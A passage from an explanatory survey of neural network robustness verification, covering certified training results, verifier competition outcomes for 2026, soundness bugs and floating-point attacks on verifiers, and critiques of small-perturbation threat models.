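| SortNet | 67.72% | 56.94% | 54.84% | 40.39% |

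With ordinary training, the seven-layer network that Mao and colleagues used labels 91.27% of unaltered images correctly. CC-Dist's accuracy is about 10 points lower at 2/255 and 36 points lower at 8/255. Much of that loss comes from making the network provable, since De Palma's adversarially trained teachers had 88.23% and 78.16%. Accuracy under attack was also lower than the teachers', falling from 73.26% to 70.71% at 2/255 and from 41.62% to 36.80% at 8/255. A certified network therefore loses some robustness that is probably real, but most of the robustness it keeps can be proved.

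On easier problems, training for provable robustness lowers accuracy only slightly. For MNIST at ε = 0.1, AD-CERT has 99.25% accuracy on unaltered digits, compared with 99.50% for ordinary training. On harder data, even the best certified networks do poorly. On a version of ImageNet shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, CC-Dist labels 28.17% of images correctly and can be proved robust on 13.96% at ε = 1/255.

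Progress at 8/255 has been slow. Plain interval training (IBP), essentially a 2018 method, is within 0.6 points of the best certified accuracy for any ReLU network in the table, although newer methods have improved accuracy on unaltered images by 5 to 7 points. Careful tuning of older methods has also erased much of the apparent progress elsewhere. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, the best newer methods lead IBP by 0.52 points in published results, but by only 0.15 points when Mao and colleagues tuned every method in the same way.

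Different certified networks also tend to fail on the same images. Mao and colleagues counted 5,206 CIFAR-10 test images for which none of their six certified networks had a proof at 8/255. If the networks had failed independently, the expected number would have been 766. Some images may lie too close to another class, or the six methods may share a weakness, since all of them rely on intervals.

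All these accuracies are probably a little too high as estimates for new images, because De Palma acknowledges tuning the settings on the evaluation images, as is common in this field. The proofs still hold for each verified image, regardless of how the network was chosen.

### How much depends on the random seed?

Training starts from random weights and takes the images in random order, so a different random seed gives a different network. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small MNIST networks that differed only in their seeds. They stopped training each one when it reached 99.4% test accuracy, then ran α,β-CROWN on the same 100 images with a limit of five minutes per image.

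The networks' test accuracies had a standard deviation of 0.057 points. At ε = 0.007, their certified accuracies averaged 54.3% with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. In a second experiment, on images of the Martian surface that may show frost, the standard deviation of certified accuracy was between 4.9 and 11.8 points, depending on ε. Le and Cao compare these deviations with the improvements in eleven papers on certified robustness. The papers' largest improvements range from 2 to 10 points and are reported without confidence intervals.

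The comparison is not quite fair to those papers. Le and Cao's networks were trained in the ordinary way, which does not make proofs easier, and the balls were tiny. The average certified accuracy fell from 81.6% at ε = 0.006 to 22.3% at 0.008. At that rate, a standard deviation of 28.9 points corresponds to a difference of only about 0.001 in the radius the verifier can handle. Many of the failures may also be timeouts on images where the network is robust.

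Certified training is much more stable. Mao and colleagues repeated their CIFAR-10 runs with three seeds, and the standard deviation of certified accuracy was between 0.09 and 0.68 points. That is enough to make the ranking of methods at 8/255 uncertain. IBP averaged 34.99%, SABR 34.97%, MTL-IBP 35.23% and STAPS 35.32%, with standard deviations between 0.18 and 0.62. Mao and colleagues also note that earlier papers ran three seeds and reported only the best. Le and Cao's call for confidence intervals is therefore justified, even though their own figures greatly overstate the variation in certified training.

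Choosing the best of several seeds does not invalidate any proof, because each proof concerns one particular network. However, the chosen network may not be easier to verify on new images. Le and Cao split their 100 images into halves and compared the ten networks' results on each. The correlation between halves was at least 0.966 on MNIST but as low as 0.311 on the Mars images. With ten networks and 50 images per half, the lower figure is very uncertain.

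### Networks that limit their own sensitivity

SortNet's lead at 8/255 comes from a different approach. Its architecture guarantees a Lipschitz constant of 1 under the L∞ norm, so changing every pixel by at most ε changes each score by at most ε, and the margin by at most 2ε. At ε = 8/255, one run of the network is therefore enough to prove robustness for any correctly classified image with a margin above 0.063, without relaxation or branch and bound.

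In an ordinary layer, small changes to many inputs can add up to a large change in the output. Networks related to SortNet replace the weighted sum with a distance, such as the largest value of |xᵢ − wᵢ| over all inputs i. Changing every xᵢ by at most ε changes this maximum by at most ε, however many inputs there are, and the same bound holds for a stack of such layers.

The design is difficult to train because only one input determines the maximum at any moment, so most weights receive no gradient. SortNet also does worse than the mixed methods at 2/255, and on TinyImageNet its certified accuracy is 18.18%, compared with AD-CERT's 28.19%. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks may have fundamental limitations at larger ε and suggests trying distillation on Lipschitz networks.

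### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed in 2019, doesn't analyse the network's layers at all. It builds a new classifier that adds Gaussian noise to the image many times, runs the network on each noisy copy, and returns the most common label. If the network gives that label with probability at least p > ½, the new classifier's label can't change within an L2 distance of

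σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the distance is about 1.16. Since nobody can compute p exactly, the method estimates a lower bound from random samples. The guarantee therefore holds only with high probability, such as 99.9%, and it applies to the averaged classifier, not to the original network.

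Smoothing works best under the L2 norm. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so an L∞ ball of radius ε contains points at an L2 distance of √3072 × ε, or about 55ε, from its center. To cover that ball, an L2 guarantee needs a radius of 0.43 when ε is 2/255 and 1.74 when ε is 8/255. Mao and colleagues compared their results with a recent smoothing method at several noise levels. The smoothing method's best certified accuracy was 51.98% at 2/255 and 14.57% at 8/255, while MTL-IBP reached 64.41% and 35.41%.

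Smoothing only needs to run the network, so it can handle larger networks than convex relaxations can. But each prediction requires many runs, which Jovanović and colleagues consider unsuitable for some applications.

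## How far do present verifiers reach, and can their answers be trusted?

A robustness guarantee depends on a verifier that finishes in a reasonable time and gives a correct answer. The best evidence on both points comes from VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural network verifiers that began in 2020. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report the latest results, from July 2026, in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

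### How the competition works

Each test, called an instance, consists of a network, a property and a time limit. Related instances form a benchmark. The organisers run every tool on rented cloud machines of equal cost. The time limits in a benchmark should normally total no more than six hours, so individual limits range from seconds to minutes.

A tool earns 10 points for each correct answer, whether it proves the property or finds a counterexample. It gets nothing for a timeout or an "unknown", and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. The organisers then rescale the points on each benchmark so that the best tool gets 100. A benchmark with 12 instances therefore counts as much as one with 1,080.

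Under the competition's scoring, one wrong answer cancels fifteen correct ones. On one benchmark in 2026, the verifier NeuralSAT gave 963 correct answers and 86 wrong ones, which left it with −3,270 points and a score of zero. Even so, a tool gains on average by guessing whenever it is more than 93.75% sure. SobolBox, another entrant, does roughly this. Like an attack, it looks for violations by sampling the network at many inputs and searching near the most extreme outputs, but it reports a proof if nothing it finds comes close to a violation. Its author describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound".

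Nobody knows the right answer for most instances, so the organisers accept a claimed proof unless another tool produces a counterexample that they can reproduce. A false proof therefore goes unrecorded if no tool finds one.

### The 2026 results

Thirteen tools competed in the regular track, which had 24 benchmarks and 3,373 instances. α,β-CROWN came first with 2,344 of a possible 2,400 points. It solved 3,164 instances (94%), proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182.

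Vibecheck came second with 2,278.6 points and no recorded errors. Two developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. PyRAT, a verifier based on zonotopes, came third with 1,813.6 points.

| Network type | Instances | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | PyRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 1,742 | 1,714 | 1,714 | 1,595 |
| Mainly convolutional | 1,087 | 985 | 953 | 732 |
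| Transformers and other mixed designs | 544 | 465 | 441 | 352 |

The first row includes the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks. All three tools solved all 186 instances for these networks, each within about two minutes, whereas some of the original proofs took Reluplex many hours.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 2,575 regular-track instances that year. The winner's total has grown since then, but the regular track has also grown, from 16 benchmarks to 24, so the increase does not measure progress. The organisers would like to keep some benchmarks fixed so that they can compare one year with the next.

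Many of the instances are also easy. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, runs a PGD attack and then computes α-CROWN bounds without splitting the problem into cases. It solved 1,551 instances, or 46%, including 149 of 150 on a benchmark of malware classifiers. Verifiers that use branch and bound do better on the remaining instances.

### Large networks are not always the hard ones

The largest network in the competition is VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier with 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of the network's properties. The vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, have about 70,000 parameters, but α,β-CROWN left 77 of their 200 instances unsolved.

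| Networks | Parameters | Input values | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 (ImageNet) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Residual network (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Residual networks (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Binarised networks (traffic signs) | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,288 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Vision transformers (CIFAR-10) | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
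| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |

*Results for α,β-CROWN. Residual networks are convolutional networks with shortcuts between layers.*

The perturbations explain part of this. Some of the VGG-16 properties allow only one pixel to change, which leaves most of the ReLUs stable, so a proof for VGG-16 can involve far less uncertainty than the network's size suggests. The transformer properties let every pixel value change by up to 1/255. Transformers also multiply input-dependent quantities together and apply softmax inside the network, so a verifier has more kinds of nonlinear function to relax.

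The share of proofs also depends on the choice of images. For the transformers, the α,β-CROWN team removed images on which a strong PGD attack succeeded and images that a simple CROWN-like method could easily prove. The share on an unfiltered test set could be quite different.

One benchmark mixes original networks with versions rewritten by the program ReluSplitter. The rewriting makes a network harder to verify by making more of its ReLUs unstable, but does not change its outputs. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 120 instances, while SuperSimple solved 52.

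A good verifier can also fail on a very small network. The controller benchmark lsnc has a network with 275 parameters and six inputs. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each proved 68 of the benchmark's 80 properties and refuted the other 12, while PyRAT proved none.

### Where certified training outruns verification

The hardest robustness problems for ordinary convolutional networks come from certified training. One 2026 benchmark uses six networks trained with MTL-IBP, the method that averages an attack loss and an interval loss. Its designer first ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Of the 60,000 runs, 2,994 timed out. The two CIFAR-10 networks for ε = 2/255 had the most timeouts:

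| Network | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-layer | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| Seven-layer, wider | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |

The narrower network has a higher certified accuracy than any of the CIFAR-10 networks compared earlier. The wider one appears to be less robust, but the timeouts make this uncertain. If all the timed-out images were robust, the wider network's robust accuracy would be 74.61% and the narrower one's 72.62%. Determining which network is more robust would require a faster verifier or many more hours of computation.

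The competition used ten images for each of the six networks. For each network, α,β-CROWN had previously taken less than 100 seconds on four images and between 100 and 1,000 seconds on three, and had timed out on the other three. In the competition, it solved 38 of the 60 instances, with 27 proofs and 11 counterexamples. Vibecheck solved 33, NeuralSAT 20 and PyRAT 16. SuperSimple found 11 counterexamples but no proofs, so finding the adversarial inputs was much easier than proving that none existed.

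### From image classifiers to controllers and databases

Many of the benchmarks no longer concern image classifiers. The lsnc network, for example, combines a controller for a small drone with a model of how the drone moves. The property to verify is that the drone will settle towards a stable state from anywhere in a given region. Another benchmark, cersyve, checks safety certificates for controllers over the whole range of allowed states, not just around individual data points.

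The networks in the database benchmark nn4sys predict where a record is stored or how many records a query will return. Some properties limit the size of the error. Others require that a larger input never gives a smaller prediction, which involves comparing two inputs. α,β-CROWN proved all 194 instances. It also solved 68 of 69 instances in a benchmark of networks that predict power flows in an electricity grid, where the properties limit how far a prediction can violate physical and engineering constraints.

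The largest benchmark, safeNLP, tests two sentence classifiers. One recognises questions about whether a chatbot is human, and the other recognises medical queries. A language model turns each sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the benchmark reduces this list to 30 values. Each sentence was reworded in many ways, and the classifier must give the same label to every point in the smallest box that contains all the resulting embeddings.

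α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 1,080 safeNLP instances, proving 418 and refuting 662. A refutation here is harder to interpret than one for an image. Every point in an image's ε-ball is, apart from rounding, an image that someone could display, but a point in an embedding box may not correspond to any sentence. The proofs also cover only the small classifier, so a rewording whose embedding falls outside the box has no guarantee.

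The competition's new file format, VNN-LIB 2.0, can also express properties that involve several networks or several runs of the same network. Global robustness is one such property, so tools that support the format could be tested on it in future competitions.

### When verifiers make mistakes

A mathematical method can be sound while the program that implements it has bugs. In 2026, the organisers recorded 955 wrong answers from a new tool called Agate, 94 from NeuralSAT, 58 from nnenum and one from α,β-CROWN. These totals include invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs. Agate's developer blames its poor result partly on a last-minute bug that corrupted its counterexamples.

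The vision transformer benchmark shows how hard it can be to judge a claimed proof. A tool named ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances, 77 more than α,β-CROWN, and got full marks because no other tool found a counterexample. This result accounts for 38.5 of the 56 points that α,β-CROWN lost. ACT may have a better method for transformers, but its results on other benchmarks give reason for doubt. It made ten recorded errors on them and proved only 35 instances on CIFAR-100, where α,β-CROWN proved 127.

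In 2023, the verifier Marabou similarly reported that it had proved every instance of the same benchmark. *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) says the α,β-CROWN team discovered that some of these answers were unsound. Marabou had passed the problems to the commercial solver Gurobi, which can report that no counterexample exists even when one should exist.

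Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, created a benchmark to catch such errors. They trained 26 small networks on random data and planted adversarial inputs at known positions, so that any claimed proof for the surrounding region had to be false. The training loss had two parts:

- The first part made each network mislabel its planted inputs, but only by a narrow margin, because a clear mistake would be easier for an attack to find.
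- The second part was adversarial training, which removed other adversarial inputs. Each training step reused perturbations from up to 300 recent epochs, because training on only the newest ones tended to undo earlier progress.

Zhou and colleagues then attacked the networks with AutoAttack and with PGD, using 1,000 random starts of 5,000 steps each. They kept only the regions where both attacks failed, which left 206 of the 260 planted inputs. In the two networks they examined more closely, these hidden inputs were on average less than 0.001 from a correctly labelled point, in balls of size 0.2 and 0.5. A strong, standard set of attacks can therefore miss an adversarial input. The benchmark mixes these 206 cases with ordinary instances, so a developer can't assume that every proof is wrong.

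Three of the four verifiers tested gave false proofs. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both failed on networks with average pooling, a layer that replaces each small block of values with its mean. On one such network, the usual version of each tool reported that nine regions contained no counterexamples, though each region had one hidden in it. Both tools relied on the same software library, which calculated bounds as if neighbouring blocks never overlapped, so the bounds were invalid when they did. The library's developers have since fixed the bug.

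The 2023 version of Marabou gave false proofs for 19 of 20 regions on transformers and for all ten regions on a network with tanh activations. PyRAT gave no false proofs, but it did not support the transformers.

The pooling bug shows that verifiers sharing a library can make the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. SuperSimple also uses the library involved. An independently written tool such as Vibecheck provides a better check, although having most of its code written by an AI model does not by itself make it reliable.

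The 2026 competition included a new SoundnessBench with 60 instances on two larger networks. Five tools each reported 14 proofs, so some of the properties are presumably true. α,β-CROWN found 45 valid counterexamples and Vibecheck found 39, so the best tools could now find many of the planted inputs. α,β-CROWN also made its only recorded error of the year on this benchmark.

### Proofs about real numbers, programs with rounding

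Even a verifier without programming bugs can be wrong about the network that people actually run. Proofs usually treat a network's calculations as exact, but computers use floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a limited number of digits and rounds after each operation. In the common 32-bit format, 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴. The order of operations therefore matters:

- (2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ gives 0.
- (2²⁴ − 2²⁴) + 1 gives 1.

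Computing a network's output involves adding up thousands of products. The verifier and the program that runs the network both round as they calculate, and they may add the products in different orders, so their rounding errors can differ. If the exact lowest margin in a region is 0.0000001, a rounding error of 0.0000002 can change the label.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, turned this into an attack on MIPVerify, the complete verifier that Tjeng and colleagues had built. It has three steps:

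1. Take an image that MIPVerify has proved robust and darken it until the proof only just succeeds. Darkening it by a further factor of less than one ten-millionth would make the proof fail.
2. Use the verifier to find the point in the ε-ball with the lowest margin, which is now almost zero.
3. Make tiny random changes to that point, staying inside the ball, and keep those that lower the margin in the program that runs the network.

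The test covered 32 MNIST and 32 CIFAR-10 images, each with five ways of computing a convolution, for 320 cases in all. In 82 of them, it found an adversarial input inside a ball that MIPVerify had declared safe. The rate was highest, at 32 of 64 cases, for a fast graphics-processor method with larger rounding errors.

Jia and Rinard chose the brightness of each image to make the proof as fragile as possible, so these 82 failures don't mean that a quarter of ordinary proofs are wrong. The random changes always worked when the margin at the starting point was below 0.00000083, and the largest margin at which they worked was 0.00032. An honestly trained network of this size with a proven margin of 0.1 would probably be safe from this attack.

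Looser verifiers have some accidental protection. CROWN proved 29 of the 32 original MNIST images robust but none of the darkened ones, because its bounds are too loose to prove a margin close to zero. Jia and Rinard could still fool CROWN by designing a network whose label depends on a neuron that is always off in exact arithmetic but can switch on through rounding.

Jia and Rinard warn that proving robustness for a slightly larger ball, or demanding a minimum margin, gives no guarantee unless someone has proved a limit on the rounding error. An attacker who controls the weights can also multiply the scores until a rounding error looks like a large margin.

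### Networks that recognise the machine they run on

An attacker who supplies the network can do much more. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) distinguishes theoretically sound verifiers, which give correct bounds on the network's exact output, from practically sound ones, which give correct bounds on every output the running program could produce. The paper proves that theoretical soundness does not imply practical soundness.

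A small detector added to an MNIST network demonstrates the difference. One such detector computes 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ from left to right, which gives 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic. The result switches a hidden set of wrong answers on or off. The network labelled 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic, but only 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic.

Other detectors respond to the order in which numbers are added, which can depend on how many images the program processes together. On a graphics processor running the PyTorch library, one altered network had an accuracy of 0.11% when it processed images one at a time and 98.11% when it processed them ten at a time.

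Szász and colleagues tested eight verification methods, some in several configurations, including MIPVerify, DeepPoly and β-CROWN. All caught the easiest order-based detector but missed the precision detector and the hardest order-based detector. The hardest order-based detector is more of a theoretical threat, since none of the eight environments they tried triggered it.

The same study describes an earlier attack by Zombori and colleagues (2021), which instead exploits rounding errors inside the verifier. Their network causes numerical errors in the optimisation software that some verifiers use. In the tests by Szász and colleagues, the attack succeeded against MIPVerify and two other tools that rely on such software, but not against β-CROWN or DeepPoly, which rely on bound propagation.

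These networks contain weights that ordinary training would be very unlikely to produce, so the results are weak evidence of how often proofs fail by accident. The results matter when the verifier is meant to protect against the person who supplied the network. Someone who downloads a network and accepts it because it passes verification has no guarantee unless the proof also covers the machine and software that will run it.

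### Counterexamples that depend on the hardware

Rounding also affects refutations. In 2025, the organisers of VNN-COMP found counterexamples that violated the property on one machine but not on another. They therefore scored the competition twice, once requiring counterexamples to violate the property exactly on their own machine and once allowing them to miss by up to one millionth.

This tiny allowance increased the number of recorded wrong answers from 62 to 495, because each additional counterexample the organisers accepted could make another tool's proof count as an error. SobolBox accounted for most of the increase, with its errors rising from 55 to 437. α,β-CROWN had no errors under either rule.

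Neither rule is satisfactory. The strict rule can reject a counterexample that works on the user's machine. The tolerant rule can count a correct proof as an error, because a property that is true as written can become false when its limits are relaxed.

Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample must lie exactly inside the specified input region. The organisers then run it with a fixed version of the software. If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample is valid and any tool that claimed a proof loses points. If the output falls short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool that found the counterexample still gets full marks, but competing proofs also stand, so two tools can receive full marks for opposite answers. Ladner and colleagues describe the rule as a compromise and acknowledge that their reference program also rounds.

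### Safer arithmetic and checkable proofs

A verifier that always rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up keeps the exact value between them despite its own rounding errors, though the bounds become slightly looser. DeepPoly and DeepZ do this, and PyRAT's developers say that it is sound under floating-point arithmetic on ordinary processors. They do not extend that claim to graphics processors, which PyRAT uses for larger networks.

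DeepPoly and DeepZ still missed two of the detectors because careful rounding inside the verifier does not account for the deployed program adding numbers in a different order. Szász and colleagues show that the bounds do hold if the program always uses one known order and the verifier uses the same order, precision and rounding rules. If the order can vary, the verifier has to cover every possible order, and they suspect that finding the worst one is NP-hard.

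To guard against programming errors, a verifier can write out its proof for a separate program to check. Counterexamples can already be checked independently by running the network on them. A branch-and-bound proof could list the cases and give a linear lower bound on the margin for each.

The two-input network with margin ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − 0.1 would need only two entries at ε = 0.4. One covers x₁ ≥ x₂, where the margin is at least 0.1, and the other covers x₁ < x₂, where it is at least 0.6. The checker has to confirm that the two cases cover the whole square and that both bounds are correct. It can do this in exact fractions, regardless of how the verifier found the cases or chose its relaxations. The checker can be much simpler than the verifier, so its code is easier to inspect. But for a hard problem, the list could have millions of entries.

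Some verifiers already produce checkable proofs, but Zhou and colleagues note that each method works only with a particular verifier. The organisers of VNN-COMP hope to eventually require a checkable proof for every claim that no counterexample exists. Such a requirement would have settled the dispute over ACT's 200 transformer proofs. But even a checked proof about exact arithmetic doesn't guarantee that the running program behaves like the mathematical network.

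Quantised networks can close this gap by restricting weights and intermediate values to multiples of fixed steps. If the steps are large enough compared with the possible rounding error, the program can round each result back to its exact value. Binarised networks are the extreme case, with weights or intermediate values of only +1 and −1, and Jia and Rinard note that exact verifiers for them exist. The general-purpose tools in the 2026 competition had less success with the binarised traffic-sign networks, finding counterexamples for up to 36 of the 45 instances but proving none of the rest.

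## Does a proof over a small region address the danger that prompted it?

People worry that someone could use adversarial inputs to cause harm. A robustness proof rules out misclassification under slight changes to one labelled image, so its practical value depends on whether attackers and accidents produce such changes.

### What real attackers can do

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, found that well over fifty papers on defences assume much the same attacker, who receives a random image from the dataset and may change it by up to ε. They looked for real systems that face such an attacker, and sorted attackers by the inputs they are free to use:

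| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input with changes that nobody could notice | None found |
| A given input with any change that keeps its content | Pirates crop or refilm a pay-per-view boxing match to get it past a copyright filter |
| Any input that looks genuine | Banned visitors disguise their faces to fool a camera while guards watch for odd behaviour |
| Any input that carries a certain content | Spammers and malware writers evade a filter |
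| Anything at all | A thief tries to unlock a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

Some of these attackers would benefit from subtle changes, such as by delaying the victim's discovery of the attack, but none of them needs subtlety. The pirates' viewers, for instance, accept a badly cropped picture.

The most common example in the literature is a stop sign with a faint pattern that fools self-driving cars. Gilmer and colleagues point out that an attacker could instead put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. Wind also knocks signs down, so a self-driving car has to handle missing signs anyway.

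An even simpler attack is to submit unaltered images until the network gets one wrong. The ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network in Mao and colleagues' comparison mislabels 8.73% of unaltered images, so this takes about 11 tries on average. Certified training makes this attack easier. De Palma's certified network for ε = 2/255 mislabels 18.45%, so the attacker needs only about 5 tries on average.

Robustness to small changes also does not carry over to larger ones. Gilmer and colleagues tested the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained adversarially, which was then the best defence under the L∞ norm. When they altered only background pixels, away from the digit's strokes, accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing random straight lines across the image also caused errors, with a median of six attempts per error. People could still read the digits in both cases.

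Ian Goodfellow, who contributed to the paper, disagreed with its emphasis on ordinary test error. Test error measures how often a network makes mistakes when nobody is trying to cause them, but an attacker can repeat a predictable mistake at will. Goodfellow argued that the right balance depends on how often attackers are present. In one of the paper's examples, a defended network is preferable to an undefended one only if attackers are present at least 7.1% of the time.

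The same calculation works for certified networks. Suppose attacks always succeed against the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, which labels 91.27% of unaltered images correctly. De Palma's network for 2/255 has 81.55% accuracy on unaltered images and 64.60% certified accuracy. If attackers supply a share p of the inputs, the certified network is sure to make fewer mistakes when

0.8155(1 − p) + 0.6460p > 0.9127(1 − p)

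which holds for p above about 13%. For the network trained for 8/255, p has to exceed 50%. These thresholds assume that all mistakes cost the same. If a successful attack could kill someone and an ordinary mistake is a nuisance, a much smaller share of attacks would justify the certified network.

Defenders of small-perturbation tests can reasonably reply to Gilmer and colleagues that every attacker in the table can also make small changes, so an adversarial input inside the ε-ball is a weakness against all of them. Robustness to small changes is a minimal requirement, and a network that meets it may still be easy to attack in other ways. Gilmer and colleagues report that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy chose small norms in 2014 as a toy problem that would be easy to score, hoping that solutions would carry over to harder problems. So far, the best solutions have mostly improved scores on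 the toy problem.

The criticism also has little force where the region describes real operating conditions, as the ACAS Xu properties do.

### When the ball contains another class

A fixed ε can also be too large. The ball may then contain images that truly belong to another class, and a proof that the label never changes would mean that the classifier mislabels at least one image in the ball.

*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) introduced invariance-based adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so that their true class changes but the network's prediction does not. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reported that training a network for robustness under a norm can make it more vulnerable to these examples, even inside the ε-ball.

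*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) measured how often this happens on MNIST. For each of 100 test digits, a program searched the other classes for the most similar training image, allowing small rotations and shifts. It then used that image as a guide for altering the digit within the limit. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor. Forty people then labelled the results. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

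| ε | Successful alterations by the program | Successful alterations by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

A network with a certified accuracy of 87% at ε = 0.4 gave 96% of the digits altered by the program their original labels, but it agreed with the human labels on only 63%. It agreed with people on 12% of the digits altered by hand. The proof was mathematically correct, but its specification wrongly required the label to stay the same even where the alteration had changed the digit people saw.

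If 88% of the balls contain a different digit and 87% of the images have a proof, at least 75% of the images must fall in both groups. For those images, the proof guarantees a wrong label somewhere in the ball. With 93.98%, the best certified accuracy reported earlier for MNIST at ε = 0.3, the same reasoning gives an overlap of at least 20%. These shares are rough because the sample is only fifty digits, but they cast doubt on ε = 0.3 as a target for MNIST, although researchers still use it.

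The usual limits for colour photographs, 2/255 and 8/255, look safer because they are well below the changes that have been shown to mislead people. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which changes of 25/255 reliably fooled people on CIFAR-10, and another study in which 16/255 made a cat look like a print on a shower curtain. But a small ε does not remove the problem entirely. On MNIST, even networks trained for ε below 0.1 were worse than undefended ones at detecting real changes of class at larger distances.

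Changing the norm doesn't solve the problem either. Tramèr and colleagues show a photograph of a goldfinch in which a perturbation with an L2 norm of 19 replaces the bird with a pineapple. Random noise with the same norm is imperceptible. If a classifier's label stays the same under every change of this size, it will still label the pineapple a goldfinch, but if some of these changes can alter the label, the noise might be one of them.

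They also prove that no simple distance is likely to work. If a distance always placed images of the same class closer together than images of different classes, one could label any new image correctly by copying the label of its nearest labelled neighbour. Finding such a distance is therefore as hard as classification itself. In practice, someone has to choose a cautious ε for each dataset and check with people that the labels stay the same.

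Adding small rotations and shifts during training made the networks' labels match people's more often, but networks trained to resist large perturbations still did worse than an undefended network.

### Proofs for rotations, patches and weather

A verifier needs only a mathematical description of the region, which does not have to be an ε-ball. Shifting an image by one pixel is hard to see, but it can turn a black pixel white along a sharp edge. That is a change of 1 under the L∞ norm, so no useful ε-ball includes the shifted image. A region defined by rotation can be described with one number, the angle.

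It is difficult to turn a range of rotation angles into limits on the pixels. One method finds the lowest and highest value of each pixel over the range and gives the resulting box to an ordinary verifier. When an MNIST digit turns by 5 degrees, a stroke 10 pixels from the centre moves by about 0.87 pixels, so a pixel at its edge can change by most of its range. The box allows all these pixels to change independently, so most of the images in it are not rotations of the digit.

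Cutting the range from −5 to 5 degrees into 100 slices reduces the movement within a slice to about 0.017 pixels. Each box is then roughly as wide as an ε-ball of size 2/255, but the verifier must solve 100 problems instead of one.

*Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (2022) reports that earlier verifiers with deterministic guarantees were far too slow to use in training because describing the region took so much computation. Most of the recent work it surveys instead uses randomised smoothing, whose guarantees hold only with high probability. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) describes the region with piecewise linear bounds, which can follow a pixel's changes more closely than a box can.

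It also uses Lipschitz optimisation, which relies on a limit to how fast a quantity can change. Suppose a network's margin can't change by more than 5 per degree of rotation. If someone checks the margin every 0.1 degrees, no angle is more than 0.05 degrees from a check, so a margin above 0.25 at every check proves that it stays positive over the whole range. A range of 10 degrees takes about 100 runs of the network. With 100 steps each for rotation, scale, horizontal shift and vertical shift, it would take 100 million runs, so practical methods have to concentrate on the settings most likely to cause an error.

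Because there are so few parameters, such a search can handle much larger networks than the verifiers that analyse every layer. *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-scale Neural Networks* (2023) applies its tool, GeoRobust, to popular ImageNet classifiers under combined rotation, scaling and shifting, using one computer with a single graphics card. Any such result depends on the limit on the rate of change, so it is only an estimate if that limit was estimated.

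Patches are easier to describe. A sticker covers a few pixels but can change them by any amount. A 5-by-5-pixel patch on an MNIST image gives a box in which 25 pixels are free and the other 759 are fixed. The patch fits in 576 positions, so a full proof for one image can take 576 queries. Das and colleagues showed in tests that certified training against patches makes such queries much easier to prove.

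Fog shows the limits of this approach. A crude model blends an image x with a plain grey image g, as (1 − t)x + tg, where t is the thickness of the fog. As t grows, the image moves along a straight line, and Sotoudeh and Thakur's method for finding a network's linear pieces along a line can determine the network's label at every point. But real fog hides distant objects more than near ones, so a proof based on this formula gives little assurance about how the network will label a photograph of a foggy street.

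To verify a classifier against more realistic changes, researchers can feed the output of an image-drawing program into it and verify the two together. The region is then a range of settings for the program, such as camera positions or the inputs of a generative model. The competition that Kaulen and colleagues describe included a benchmark of each kind, metaroom for camera positions and cgan for generative models. The proof covers every image the program can draw within the chosen settings, but it doesn't cover real photographs that the program could not have drawn.

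These regions come closer to what the pirates in the table can do, but no list of regions covers every change that keeps an image's content. Gilmer and colleagues suggest leaving whole families of changes out of training and then testing on them. This shows whether robustness extends to changes the designers didn't plan for, although it can't prove anything.

### From test images to future inputs

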